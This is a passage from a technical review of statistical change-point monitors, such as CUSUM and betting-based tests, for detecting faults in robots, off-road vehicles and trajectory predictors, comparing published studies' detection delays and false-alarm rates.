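Li and colleagues tested 254 simulated faults on three tasks: pushing a block, moving between two rooms and manipulating a cube. With windows of 20 transitions, the measured probability that a faulty window scored higher than a normal one was within 5 percentage points of the detectability law's prediction. For the weakest faults, residual energy scored the faulty window higher only 44 to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The shift score beat the strongest competing method by 4 to 21 percentage points, except where every method was nearly perfect.

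They also ran the continuous version with a 5% false-alarm rate. Measured and predicted delays had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 on every task, so the formula ranks faults by detection delay almost correctly. The predicted delays could still be too long or too short, because a rank correlation only compares their order.

In the tests where an alarm also corrected the commands, the correction took effect after a single block in 86 of 90 fleets on the pushing task and 43 of 60 on the cube task. That speed comes partly from pooling 50 rollouts with the same fault. The law implies that a single robot would need about 50 times as many transitions for the same evidence, and one episode has only twelve. The faults in the main tests were present from the start, so these figures don't measure the delay after a change in the middle of a rollout.

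After an alarm, the planner adjusts its commands to undo the estimated distortion. This raised success on the pushing task from 65.0% to 86.2%, close to the 87.3% without any fault. On the cube task, success rose only from 37.8% to 43.2%, compared with 52.0% without a fault. When there was no fault, correcting from the first block without waiting for an alarm lowered success on the cube task by 7.5 points.

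The physical test used a small SO-101 arm with two cameras and a world model trained on the arm's own data. A base joint was 10 degrees out of place, but the joint sensors showed no error. From the wrist camera, ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1 degrees. Correcting for it reduced the median reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as when repeating a normal reach. Across 13 faults, measured and predicted separation correlated at 0.84, which is weaker support for the law than the simulations provide. The arm's effective gain varied between blocks of normal data, so Li and colleagues compared every fault with normal data from the same session.

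The directions cover only distortions of the commands. For other disturbances, ACTUS checks whether the energy outside those directions is unusually large, but that check has the same weaknesses as residual energy.

### CUSUM on a learned world model

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021) applied CUSUM to learned dynamics models in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*. Their method, MBCD, trains a group of neural networks to predict the next state and reward as a normal distribution. It keeps a separate model and policy for each set of conditions the robot has encountered, such as a disabled joint. One CUSUM statistic per stored model compares that model with the current one, and another detects conditions that match none of them.

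The last statistic has to do without a model of the new conditions. MBCD instead imagines a prediction that always misses the actual observation by d standard deviations, where d is the smallest shift worth detecting. If z is the current model's residual in standard deviations, each measured variable adds

(z² − d²)/2

to the sum. This is residual energy minus a constant. The imagined prediction moves with the observation, so it does not define a proper distribution, and the corresponding likelihood ratio has an infinite nominal average. The guarantee that MBCD takes from CUSUM therefore does not cover this statistic. It also assumes that the models are known, whereas MBCD learns them and waits through a warm-up period until its networks agree.

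Alegre and colleagues set the threshold at 100 nats, which under the CUSUM guarantee would mean at most one false alarm in about 10⁴³ steps. This leaves a huge margin for a correct model despite the gap in the proof, but it does not prevent false alarms caused by a bad model. If d is 2 and the residuals are 2.1 times as spread out as the model claims, the sum rises by about 0.2 per step for each variable and reaches 100 in about 490 steps, even though nothing has changed.

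On a simulated running robot, MBCD detected most changes within a few steps. It did not treat a headwind as new, because the wind hardly altered the transitions, and the existing policy coped with it.

*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) applies CUSUM to the dynamics loss of DreamerV3, a widely used world model that also trains the robot's policy. DreamerV3 predicts an internal state and revises it when the next observation arrives. The dynamics loss is the size of this revision, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Yang standardizes the loss against its previous 100 values and feeds it to CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 8. The monitor receives one value per 100 frames.

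In three runs of a simulated walking task, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, or after roughly two to ten values of the loss. This was a large change, because the loss has to average about 4.5 standard deviations above its baseline to reach a threshold of 8 in two values.

None of the three runs gave a false alarm before the change, but Yang leaves calibrating for a target false-alarm rate to future work. If the values were independent and normally distributed, these settings would give one false alarm per 19,100 values, or 1.9 million frames. But Yang smooths the losses, which makes successive values dependent and false alarms more frequent. If each run had 40,000 normal frames, as in Yang's other comparisons, three runs without a false alarm after the warm-up would show only that false alarms are rarer than about one in 34,000 frames. This bound also assumes that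 the runs are independent, but all three started from the same trained model.

The alarm makes the robot discard most of its old training data. Discarding the data sped up recovery considerably after gravity doubled. But when gravity rose by only 50%, a robot that kept its old data recovered to a score of about 900, while one that discarded it reached about 716. An unnecessary alarm could therefore impair recovery in this system too.

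### Betting against a model with stated uncertainty

A learned model is never exactly right, so a monitor that tests whether the model is exact will eventually raise an alarm. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) test the weaker claim that the true probabilities lie within ranges given by the model. Within these ranges, the probabilities may vary from step to step and depend on the whole history.

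In the example, a robot moves along a line of cells. In the model, a command to move left or right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise the robot slips the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. Both rates are outside the model's range.

The monitor starts with one dollar and bets against the model. When the robot tries to move right, the monitor can place a bet that multiplies its money by 1.1 if the robot succeeds and by 0.4 if it slips. The bet is fair because even at the highest success rate the model permits, the average payoff is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. Under the real wind, the bet gains 0.045 nats per step on average. The monitor raises an alarm when it reaches 20 dollars, which would take about 67 steps if the robot always tried to move right. By Ville's inequality,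 the probability of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%.

A bet can have a high average payoff and still be a bad one. Staking everything on a successful move pays 1/0.85 dollars per dollar if the move succeeds. Under the wind, the average payoff is 1.12 dollars per dollar, but the first slip loses all the money.

The stated uncertainty lengthens the delay. The best bet against the whole range uses 85% as the model's prediction, the permitted value closest to the truth, and needs about 59 steps. If the model had predicted exactly 75%, the best bet would have needed only 21. A wind half as strong would give success rates of 85% and 65%, exactly at the edges of the range, and no monitor with this false-alarm guarantee could reliably detect it.

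The information available to the bettor also affects the delay. Kurečka and colleagues compare several monitors on a line of 13 cells, with a robot that tries to move left 90% of the time:

| What the monitor uses to choose its bets | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|
| The true wind, known in advance | 130 |
| Coordinates of the current and next cells | 350 |
| Only the probability the model gave to each outcome | 1,200 |
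| Separate estimates for every cell and command | 2,100 |

The monitor in the last row has to gather evidence about the wind separately in each cell, although the wind is the same everywhere. The coordinates let a monitor combine the evidence from all cells.

A monitor that uses only the predicted probabilities can miss the wind completely. Suppose the robot tries to move left and right equally often, and the model predicts a 25% chance of a slip on every move, the middle of the range. Slips occur in 5% of moves to the right and 45% of moves to the left, which averages to 25%. A scoring rule that only checks how often outcomes with a predicted probability of 25% occur will not detect the error, however long it runs. Residual energy has a similar weakness whenever errors in different situations offset each other.

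Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for models of this kind, any monitor can be matched by a betting monitor that has the same false-alarm guarantee and raises its alarm at least as early. Their own monitor divides its money among 300 betting rules, so the successful rules come to hold most of it.

Their experiments cover 925 combinations of environment, model error and stated uncertainty. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case where the model was correct. Among runs in which a monitor given the true model raised an alarm, their monitor missed 5.0%, compared with 15.8% for the scoring rule and 21.5% for separate estimates. The mismatch was present from the first step in these tests, so they do not measure how long the monitor takes to detect a change. The method requires a finite set of possible observations, which rules out raw camera images.

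### Testing a learned safety certificate

Some dynamics models come with a barrier certificate, a function B of the robot's state that measures danger. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability that the robot ever leaves the safe region is at most B's starting value, so a robot that starts at B = 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of leaving. But engineers now often train B as a neural network, and B may rise on average when the robot's dynamics differ from those in training.

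Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, bet on increases in B. At each step the monitor multiplies its money by

1 + stake × (new B − old B)

The monitor chooses the stake from recent changes in B and keeps it low enough that the money cannot become negative. If B does not rise on average, the money does not either, so an alarm threshold of 1/α on the money limits the chance of a false alarm in an episode to at most α. While it runs, the monitor needs only B and no model of the dynamics.

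Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on π0.5, a vision-language-action model, with faults such as rotated commands and a constant force on the hand. An alarm stopped the robot and locked its joints. The hand left a permitted box in 83 of 180 faulty rollouts without the stop, and in 19 with it. In one rollout, the alarm came at step 154, while without the stop the hand left the box at step 206. Most of the remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, too soon for enough evidence to accumulate.

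These results came from a threshold that is lower early in the episode, which weakens the false-alarm bound to about 27% when α is 10%. No fault-free rollout raised an alarm, although the bound would have allowed many false alarms. With the ordinary threshold, which keeps the bound at 10%, 40 faulty rollouts left the box instead of 19.

An alarm means that the certificate is no longer trustworthy, not necessarily that danger is imminent. In another test by Cao and colleagues, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of the runs, although none left the safe region. They also note that a robot can move toward danger without an alarm if B still behaves as required.

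Small violations are hard to detect even if they never stop. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, use similar bets for a broader class of certificates, including some that prove a robot will reach its goal. When they weakened a controller's feedback by 5%, the certificate's condition failed at every step, yet each of their three monitors detected the failure in fewer than half of 50 runs. With a 20% reduction, all three monitors detected the failure in every run, with median delays between 1,349 and 2,264 observations.

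Detection also depends on the system's state. In a simulated building with a 12% heating loss, the condition failed in only part of the state space. A monitor that weighted all past observations equally detected the failure in none of the 50 runs, because observations from regions where the condition held masked those from regions where it failed. A monitor that gave more weight to observations from similar states detected the failure in all 50, with a median delay of 732.

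*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) uses the evidence to set a safety margin for model error. The controller starts with a large margin and considers a smaller one only after a betting test has rejected the hypothesis that the error exceeds the smaller margin too often. In the paper's example, the test needs 62 consecutive steps without an exceedance to reject an exceedance probability of at least 10% at the 5% level. The method also needs a limit on how much the risk can increase afterwards, because past steps can't rule out a later change.

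### A model that keeps learning absorbs the fault

If the dynamics model keeps training while the robot runs, it learns to predict the faulty robot, and the increase in the residual disappears. Suppose a fault raises the average residual by one standard deviation, and the model's update at each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining increase. CUSUM with k = 0.5 then rises, on average, only until the increase has halved. If each update removes 1%, the sum rises by about 15 on average, which is enough to pass 8.63, the threshold that gives one false alarm an hour. If each update removes 5%, the sum rises by only about 3, and the monitor will usually miss the fault.

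Yang's rolling baseline would also adapt to gradual wear, because Yang chose it to let the loss change slowly during training without raising an alarm.

Training the predictor to account for a fault doesn't necessarily restore the robot's performance. Li and colleagues compared ACTUS with five methods that adapt the world model or add small trainable modules to it. With four of the five, the robot succeeded less often on both tasks than with no response to the fault. The best of the five raised the success rate on the pushing task by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for ACTUS. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods may have fitted the predictor to the actuator fault using too few transitions.

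An engineer can avoid the problem by keeping a frozen copy of the model as the baseline for monitoring while another copy learns.

### An accurate model of a failing robot

A residual measures how far observations differ from the model's predictions, so it can miss failures that the model predicts correctly. If a policy repeatedly closes the gripper beside a cup, a good model predicts that the gripper will come up empty, and the residual stays small. If the policy stalls, the next observation is even easier to predict, and the residual may fall.

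Averaging errors over many variables can also hide a large change in one of them. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, put socks on the rear wheels of a physical model car driven by DreamerV3. The car sometimes spun in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%. The prediction error averaged over all variables barely changed, although the error in the car's angular velocity rose sharply. If one of 20 independent residuals rises by three standard deviations, their average rises by only 0.67 of its own standard deviation.

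Domberg and Schildbach therefore also monitor the difference between predicted and actual reward, which can reveal that the task is going worse than expected. But if the model correctly predicts a low reward, there is no residual here either. Their alarm limit is three standard deviations from a rolling mean. At 20 readings a second, independent and normally distributed residuals would exceed this limit about every 18 seconds, so the limit alone gives little protection against false alarms.

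Another option is to use the model's predictions without comparing them with what happens. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) feed the predicted features to a second network trained on successful and failed rollouts. This network can learn that a predictable sequence of events usually ends in failure. On household tasks averaging more than 8,500 steps, the method's accuracy was 78% with successes and failures weighted equally, compared with 64% for the best competing method. They chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest accuracy in the same cross-validation, so both figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Unlike a monitor based on residuals, the method needs recorded failures.

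## How the rules perform on robots and vehicles

In the running example, with one false alarm an hour, a threshold on the latest score takes 82 seconds to detect the change, while CUSUM takes less than two. The example assumes that scores are independent and normally distributed and that the change is permanent. None of these assumptions may hold on a real robot, so only experiments can show whether accumulating evidence still helps. A fair comparison applies several stopping rules to the same score, tunes them to the same false-alarm rate and measures delays from a known change point. Kang and Seo's study of off-road driving meets most of these requirements.

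### Five rules on one off-road score

Kang and Seo tested their monitor, CUSP, on a wheeled robot with a forward-facing camera. A learned navigation policy drove at two of the five test sites, and a person steered by remote control at the other three. Kang and Seo defined an event as a hazard that made a human intervene. Three annotators later watched the video of each event and marked the first frame at which continuing along the path would lead into the hazard. The onset is the median of their times. An alarm between the onset and the intervention counts as a detection, while one during normal driving counts as a false alarm, even one second before an onset.

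Twice a second, a network estimates the risk over the next four seconds, divided into eight equal intervals. For interval i, it estimates the probability pᵢ that the onset falls there, given that it has not come earlier. The score combines these into the probability of an onset within four seconds:

s = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₈)

Training gives extra weight to the rare onsets, so s ranks moments by danger but is not an accurate probability. The monitor standardizes s using the median and typical spread of scores from normal driving at the same site. CUSUM then accumulates the standardized score with a reference value of k = 3.

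Kang and Seo trained the network at six other sites. The test data contain 142 events and 205 minutes of normal driving. They compared CUSUM with four other rules on the same standardized score, and each rule had a target of ten false alarms an hour. The last column of the table converts the hourly rates into counts.

| Rule | Events detected | False alarms per hour at sites I to V | Total false alarms |
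|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 85 | 7.9, 9.8, 12.9, 12.2, 7.3 | 32 |
| Threshold on the latest score | 53 | 17.8, 9.8, 0, 15.9, 6.5 | 37 |
| Exponentially weighted average | 37 | 13.8, 9.8, 6.4, 15.9, 5.7 | 35 |
| Sliding sum | 26 | 7.9, 9.8, 12.9, 14.7, 5.7 | 32 |
| Conformal martingale | 16 | 5.9, 8.4, 6.4, 19.6, 2.4 | 29 |

CUSUM detected 60% of the events and the simple threshold detected 37%, with CUSUM giving slightly fewer false alarms. At the three remote-controlled sites, each rule gave 21 false alarms, and CUSUM detected 41 of 81 events while the simple threshold detected 31. The gap was wider where the policy drove: CUSUM detected 44 of 61 events and the simple threshold detected 22. Most of that gap came from site II, where the policy kept driving into bushes and tree trunks. At site IV, the simple threshold did better, with six detections to CUSUM's four. Few of the detections were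 due to chance, because random alarms at ten an hour would fall inside a 20-second window only about 5% of the time.

The other three rules also accumulate evidence, but all of them did worse than the simple threshold, so accumulating evidence is not enough by itself. Kang and Seo attribute CUSUM's success to the different ways it treats normal driving and hazards. About 97% of normal scores are below the reference value k, so they pull the sum back toward zero, while a hazard raises the score moderately for several seconds and the sum keeps growing. The sliding sum and the weighted average have no reference value, so long stretches of slightly raised scores can push them up in normal driving, which may have forced their thresholds higher. The martingale used the bet with ε = ½. If it ran without a reset, it would lose about 23 nats per minute of normal driving at two scores a second, and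 a hazard lasting a few seconds could not make up for that.

The scores from normal driving have much heavier tails than a normal distribution. 3% of them exceed k, whereas a normal distribution would put only 0.13% of scores more than three standard deviations above the mean. Such heavy tails can hurt CUSUM too. When Kang and Seo trained the same network to predict the intervention instead of the onset, it gave scores near 1 during hazards but occasionally did so in normal driving as well. Each of these mistakes kept the sum above the threshold for many frames, and CUSUM detected only 34 events.

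When CUSUM detected a hazard, its median delay from onset was 3.7 seconds, or about seven scores, and the middle half of the delays ranged from 1.9 to 6.5 seconds. In 64 of the 85 detections, more than two seconds remained before the human intervened. These figures exclude the 57 missed events. With those included, CUSUM raised an alarm within three seconds of onset in only 22% of events. Kang and Seo give no delays for the other four rules, so their comparison shows that CUSUM detected more hazards, but not whether it detected them sooner.

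### What may have favored CUSUM

Each threshold was set from the first two minutes of normal driving at a site, or 240 scores. One alarm in two minutes is a rate of 30 an hour, so a target of ten an hour allows none, and the threshold becomes the highest score in those two minutes. By the 3/T rule, two minutes without an alarm show only that the rate is below 90 an hour. If driving conditions stayed the same, thresholds set this way would give about 30 false alarms an hour on average, so the actual rates near ten were partly due to luck or to warm-up drives that were rougher than the rest.

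A single spike during the warm-up can thus determine how many events a rule detects at that site. Kang and Seo give a 95% confidence interval of 22 to 43 events for CUSUM's lead over the simple threshold, but they calculate it by resampling events, so it does not include the uncertainty in the thresholds.

They also point out that CUSUM's false-alarm rates varied least between sites, with a standard deviation of 2.2 an hour against 3.3 to 6.4 for the other rules. The counts are too small to conclude much from. The rate of 12.9 at site III, for example, comes from two alarms in nine minutes. If every site had a true rate of ten an hour and the alarms were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.

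Tuning may also have helped CUSUM. Kang and Seo chose k = 3 by cross-validation on the training sites but report one setting for each competing rule. The sliding sum covered eight scores, and the weighted average gave the latest score a weight of 0.3. A different window or weight might have done better, particularly with a reference value subtracted from the scores first.

The network's design also suits CUSUM. In training, an onset counts fully only if the robot was clearly tilting at the time, which makes the highest scores stand out more. When all onsets had equal weight, CUSUM detected 45 events, fewer than the simple threshold did with the final score. With a network trained as an ordinary classifier, CUSUM detected nine. The choice of score therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of rule.

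Some evidence for CUSUM comes from scores that were not designed for it. Kang and Seo adapted nine existing methods, including FIPER, and tried each with a simple threshold and with CUSUM at k = 1, 2 and 3. CUSUM with k = 3 worked best for six of the nine. None of the nine methods detected more than 26 events.

At the remote-controlled sites, the network also used information that a working monitor would not have. There was no planned path, so Kang and Seo reconstructed one from where the robot went next. All five rules took the same score as input, so this probably affected the number of events detected more than the ranking of the rules.

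Kang and Seo do not treat their score as a likelihood ratio or claim CUSUM's classical guarantees. Their result is evidence that the CUSUM recursion works with a learned score, but it does not test those guarantees.

### Prediction errors in traffic

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) follows the theory more closely. A self-driving car has to predict where nearby vehicles will go, and the paper's monitor tracks the error in those predictions. Its main score is the average distance between a vehicle's predicted and actual positions over the prediction period.

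Guo and colleagues selected 2,500 scenes from each of three collections of recorded traffic: ApolloScape and nuScenes, which cover city streets, and NGSIM, which covers highways. They used two prediction models, GRIP++ and FQA. To create the unfamiliar scenes, they slightly moved one past position of a nearby vehicle to mislead the model, while keeping the vehicle's path physically plausible. On ApolloScape, this raised GRIP++'s average error from 1.68 to 4.15 meters.

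In both normal and altered scenes, a mixture of two normal distributions fits the errors approximately. CUSUM can therefore use an explicit likelihood ratio. To find out how much its accuracy matters, Guo and colleagues also tried cruder versions that replace one or both mixtures with a single normal distribution of the same mean and variance. They set all methods to the same mean time between false alarms and averaged the delay over 10,000 trials, with the change at the first step. These are the results for GRIP++ on ApolloScape:

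| Method | Average delay in samples |
|---|---|
| CUSUM, mixtures before and after the change | 3 |
| CUSUM, mixture before and single normal after | 5 |
| CUSUM, single normals before and after | 8 |
| Threshold on the latest error, relative to a moving average | 15 |
| Chi-squared test over a window | 50 |

The cruder versions of CUSUM are slower because they get less evidence from each error. Guo and colleagues report that the three versions averaged 1.98, 0.95 and 0.54 nats per sample after the change. They found the same ranking on the other datasets and with the other prediction model.

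The experiment does not show how much of CUSUM's advantage over the threshold comes from accumulating evidence. CUSUM also uses at least the mean and variance of the errors after the change, which the threshold does not. The threshold's moving average also absorbs a lasting rise, which makes the rise harder to detect. Comparing CUSUM with a fixed threshold on the likelihood ratio of the latest error would have isolated the effect of accumulation, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

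Guo and colleagues also describe a version for unknown changes, which assumes that the error distribution keeps its shape and shifts upward by at least a minimum amount. When the real shift was 2.5, a CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 detected the change, but those designed for 5 and 10 did not. This agrees with the theory for normally distributed scores, in which the CUSUM statistic no longer tends to rise after a change if the design shift is at least twice the real one.

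Some of the reported numbers conflict. For FQA on ApolloScape, the paper gives the divergence between normal and altered errors as 0.20 nats in one place and 1.01 in another. By the log(ARL)/D rule, the lower value would make the delay five times as long. It is also unclear how the results would carry over to a continuous drive, where each moment depends on the previous ones, because the test scenes were chosen at random.

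### Waiting for the true trajectory

A monitor can't calculate the full error of a prediction until the predicted events have happened. GRIP++ predicts six frames ahead on ApolloScape, 12 on nuScenes and 25 on NGSIM, so the full error is only available that many frames later. Guo and colleagues measure detection delay as though each error were available at the moment of the prediction.

Suppose the car makes a new prediction at every frame and CUSUM needs three errors from the changed conditions. The wait before each error can be measured delays the alarm from three frames after the change to about nine, or from 1.5 seconds to 4.5 at two frames a second. On NGSIM, the 25-frame wait would add more delay than almost any improvement in the stopping rule could remove.

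The monitor may be able to avoid part of the wait. When a nearby vehicle suddenly changes its behavior, predictions made shortly before the change also turn out wrong, and their errors can be measured sooner. The monitor could also check only the first predicted position, which takes one frame, although small early errors probably provide less evidence. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the error at the end of the prediction period rose by 176% on average in altered scenes, compared with 149% for the error averaged over the whole period.

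Successive six-frame predictions also share five target positions, so their errors are correlated, like those of Han and Qu's overlapping forecasts. This correlation requires a higher threshold, which would add to the delay.

### Why manipulation studies leave the question open

Results from robot arms are mixed on whether accumulating scores helps. *VLA-FAIL* monitors two scores on real and simulated tasks. The first, the disagreement between successive action plans, needs smoothing, so the monitor averages it with a weight of 0.9 on the past. After a lasting rise, the average covers 65% of the distance to its new level within 10 plans and 88% within 20. On a drawer task, heavier smoothing made failures easier to distinguish from successes but delayed the alarms. The second score, which measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in the training data, works without smoothing.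 This fits the theory, since Xie and colleagues note that CUSUM improves most on a threshold on the latest score when the change is small.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a monitor's memory more directly. Its monitor tracks how often certain internal features of a policy were active in recent frames. Removing this history lowered the probability that the monitor ranked a failed rollout above a successful one by 8 to 13 percentage points on two groups of simulated tasks. Neither study compares CUSUM with a simple threshold on the same score at the same false-alarm rate.

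Most manipulation studies cannot measure detection delay because they record only whether each rollout succeeded. *VLA-FAIL* instead uses a "penalized detection time", which is the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the episode, or 1 if the monitor misses the failure. It averages this time over failed rollouts at each level of precision, the share of alarms that come from failed rollouts. In simulation with the X-VLA policy, Sentinel's plan comparison separated failures from successes almost perfectly but had a penalized time of 0.31. The feature distance separated them less well but was faster, at 0.20. However, a chance alarm early in a failed rollout also lowers the penalized time.

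*VLA-FAIL* avoids labelling onsets because it takes a lot of work and because the choice of onset is arbitrary when a policy can retry. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) labelled 500 simulated rollouts of each of three policies frame by frame, marking when the robot first clearly departed from its task. If it later recovered and succeeded, they marked the recovery too. Podolinsky and colleagues instead had a Gemini model label the failure times from video, at about one cent per failed episode. Ahmed and colleagues define the onset as the earlier of two times. One is the last time the robot drops the object, and the other is the time by which most successful rollouts have reached a stage that the failed one never reaches.

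These studies also disagree about what an alarm before the onset means:

| Study | Source of the onset label | Treatment of an alarm before the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and Seo | Median of three annotators | False alarm |
| Ma and colleagues | People inspecting each frame | Error at that time step |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Gemini model | Early detection |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Rule based on task stages | Counted separately |

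An alarm before the onset may be a real prediction, since a policy's internal activity can change before the robot makes a visible mistake, or it may be chance. For one monitor that used a policy's full internal activity, Ahmed and colleagues found that 29 to 38% of alarms on two groups of tasks came before the onset. Under Agia's convention, all of these early alarms would count as correct.

Detector rankings can reverse depending on whether the labels apply to whole rollouts or individual time steps. Ma and colleagues compared their own detector with seven others, including ActProbe, which scores a policy's planned actions. On tasks that were not in its training data, with π0 as the policy, ActProbe had a 69.5% probability of ranking a failed rollout above a successful one, the best of the seven. For individual time steps, the corresponding figure was 55.4%, the worst of the seven and only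 slightly better than guessing.

Time-step labels alone don't ensure that an evaluation measures false alarms or alarm timing well. A detector that gives one high score in every normal 200-step rollout would still rank time steps well, yet it could raise a false alarm in every rollout. Ma and colleagues also compare the average alarm time with the average onset, so an alarm 50 steps early in one rollout would cancel out an alarm 50 steps late in another. Their detector compares single scores with a time-varying conformal threshold, and they did not test CUSUM.

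Short recordings make the rules harder to tell apart. On Ahmed and colleagues' physical robot, the operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of the frames in failed attempts showed the failure, compared with about 65% in their simulations with the OpenVLA policy. In the running example, CUSUM takes about two seconds on average to detect a failure, so the recording would often end before a rule that accumulates evidence raised an alarm. Stopping the robot protects the equipment, but it also removes the data needed to measure each rule's detection time.

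Few studies have enough calibration rollouts to match false-alarm rates closely. *VLA-FAIL* uses 20 successful rollouts on each real task and allows a false-alarm probability of 5%, so the threshold is the highest of the 20 rollouts' peak scores. One outlier can raise it far above the usual scores. On a block task with X-VLA, the feature distance separated failures from successes fairly well, but at this threshold it detected only 7% of failures.

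When the threshold is the highest of 20 peaks, the real false-alarm probability can easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 14%, depending on the calibration set. One rule may therefore detect more failures than another just because its threshold happens to be lower. With about 400 calibration rollouts, the range would narrow to 3–7%.

Podolinsky and colleagues observed this variation when they calibrated their monitor with a standard conformal threshold in 14 runs, at several false-alarm targets. Even on familiar tasks, the actual false-alarm rate met the target in only 57 to 71% of runs. On unfamiliar tasks, which the conformal guarantee does not cover, at most 21% of runs met the target.

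### Shiryaev–Roberts has no robot results to compare

A brief literature search found no tests of the Shiryaev–Roberts rule on a robot. It returned theoretical papers and the hospital study of potassium levels.

The rule's optimality theorem applies to changes that come after many dismissed false alarms. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* gives the example of target-tracking software, which may start following a false target and then drop it when a separate check fails to confirm it. A person supervising an off-road robot could dismiss false alarms in the same way.

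Kang and Seo's test sites do not match that situation, however, because the recordings contain 142 real hazards but only 32 false alarms from CUSUM. The theorem would better fit ordinary journeys, where a robot might go for hours without a hazard.

Shiryaev–Roberts would also need Kang and Seo's score converted into something like a likelihood ratio, which the score's heavy tails make difficult. Even then, its detection delay would probably differ from CUSUM's by less than the interval between scores, as in the running example. At Kang and Seo's sampling rate, that is less than half a second. An experiment with 142 events, and onsets that annotators judge by eye, would be unlikely to detect such a small difference.
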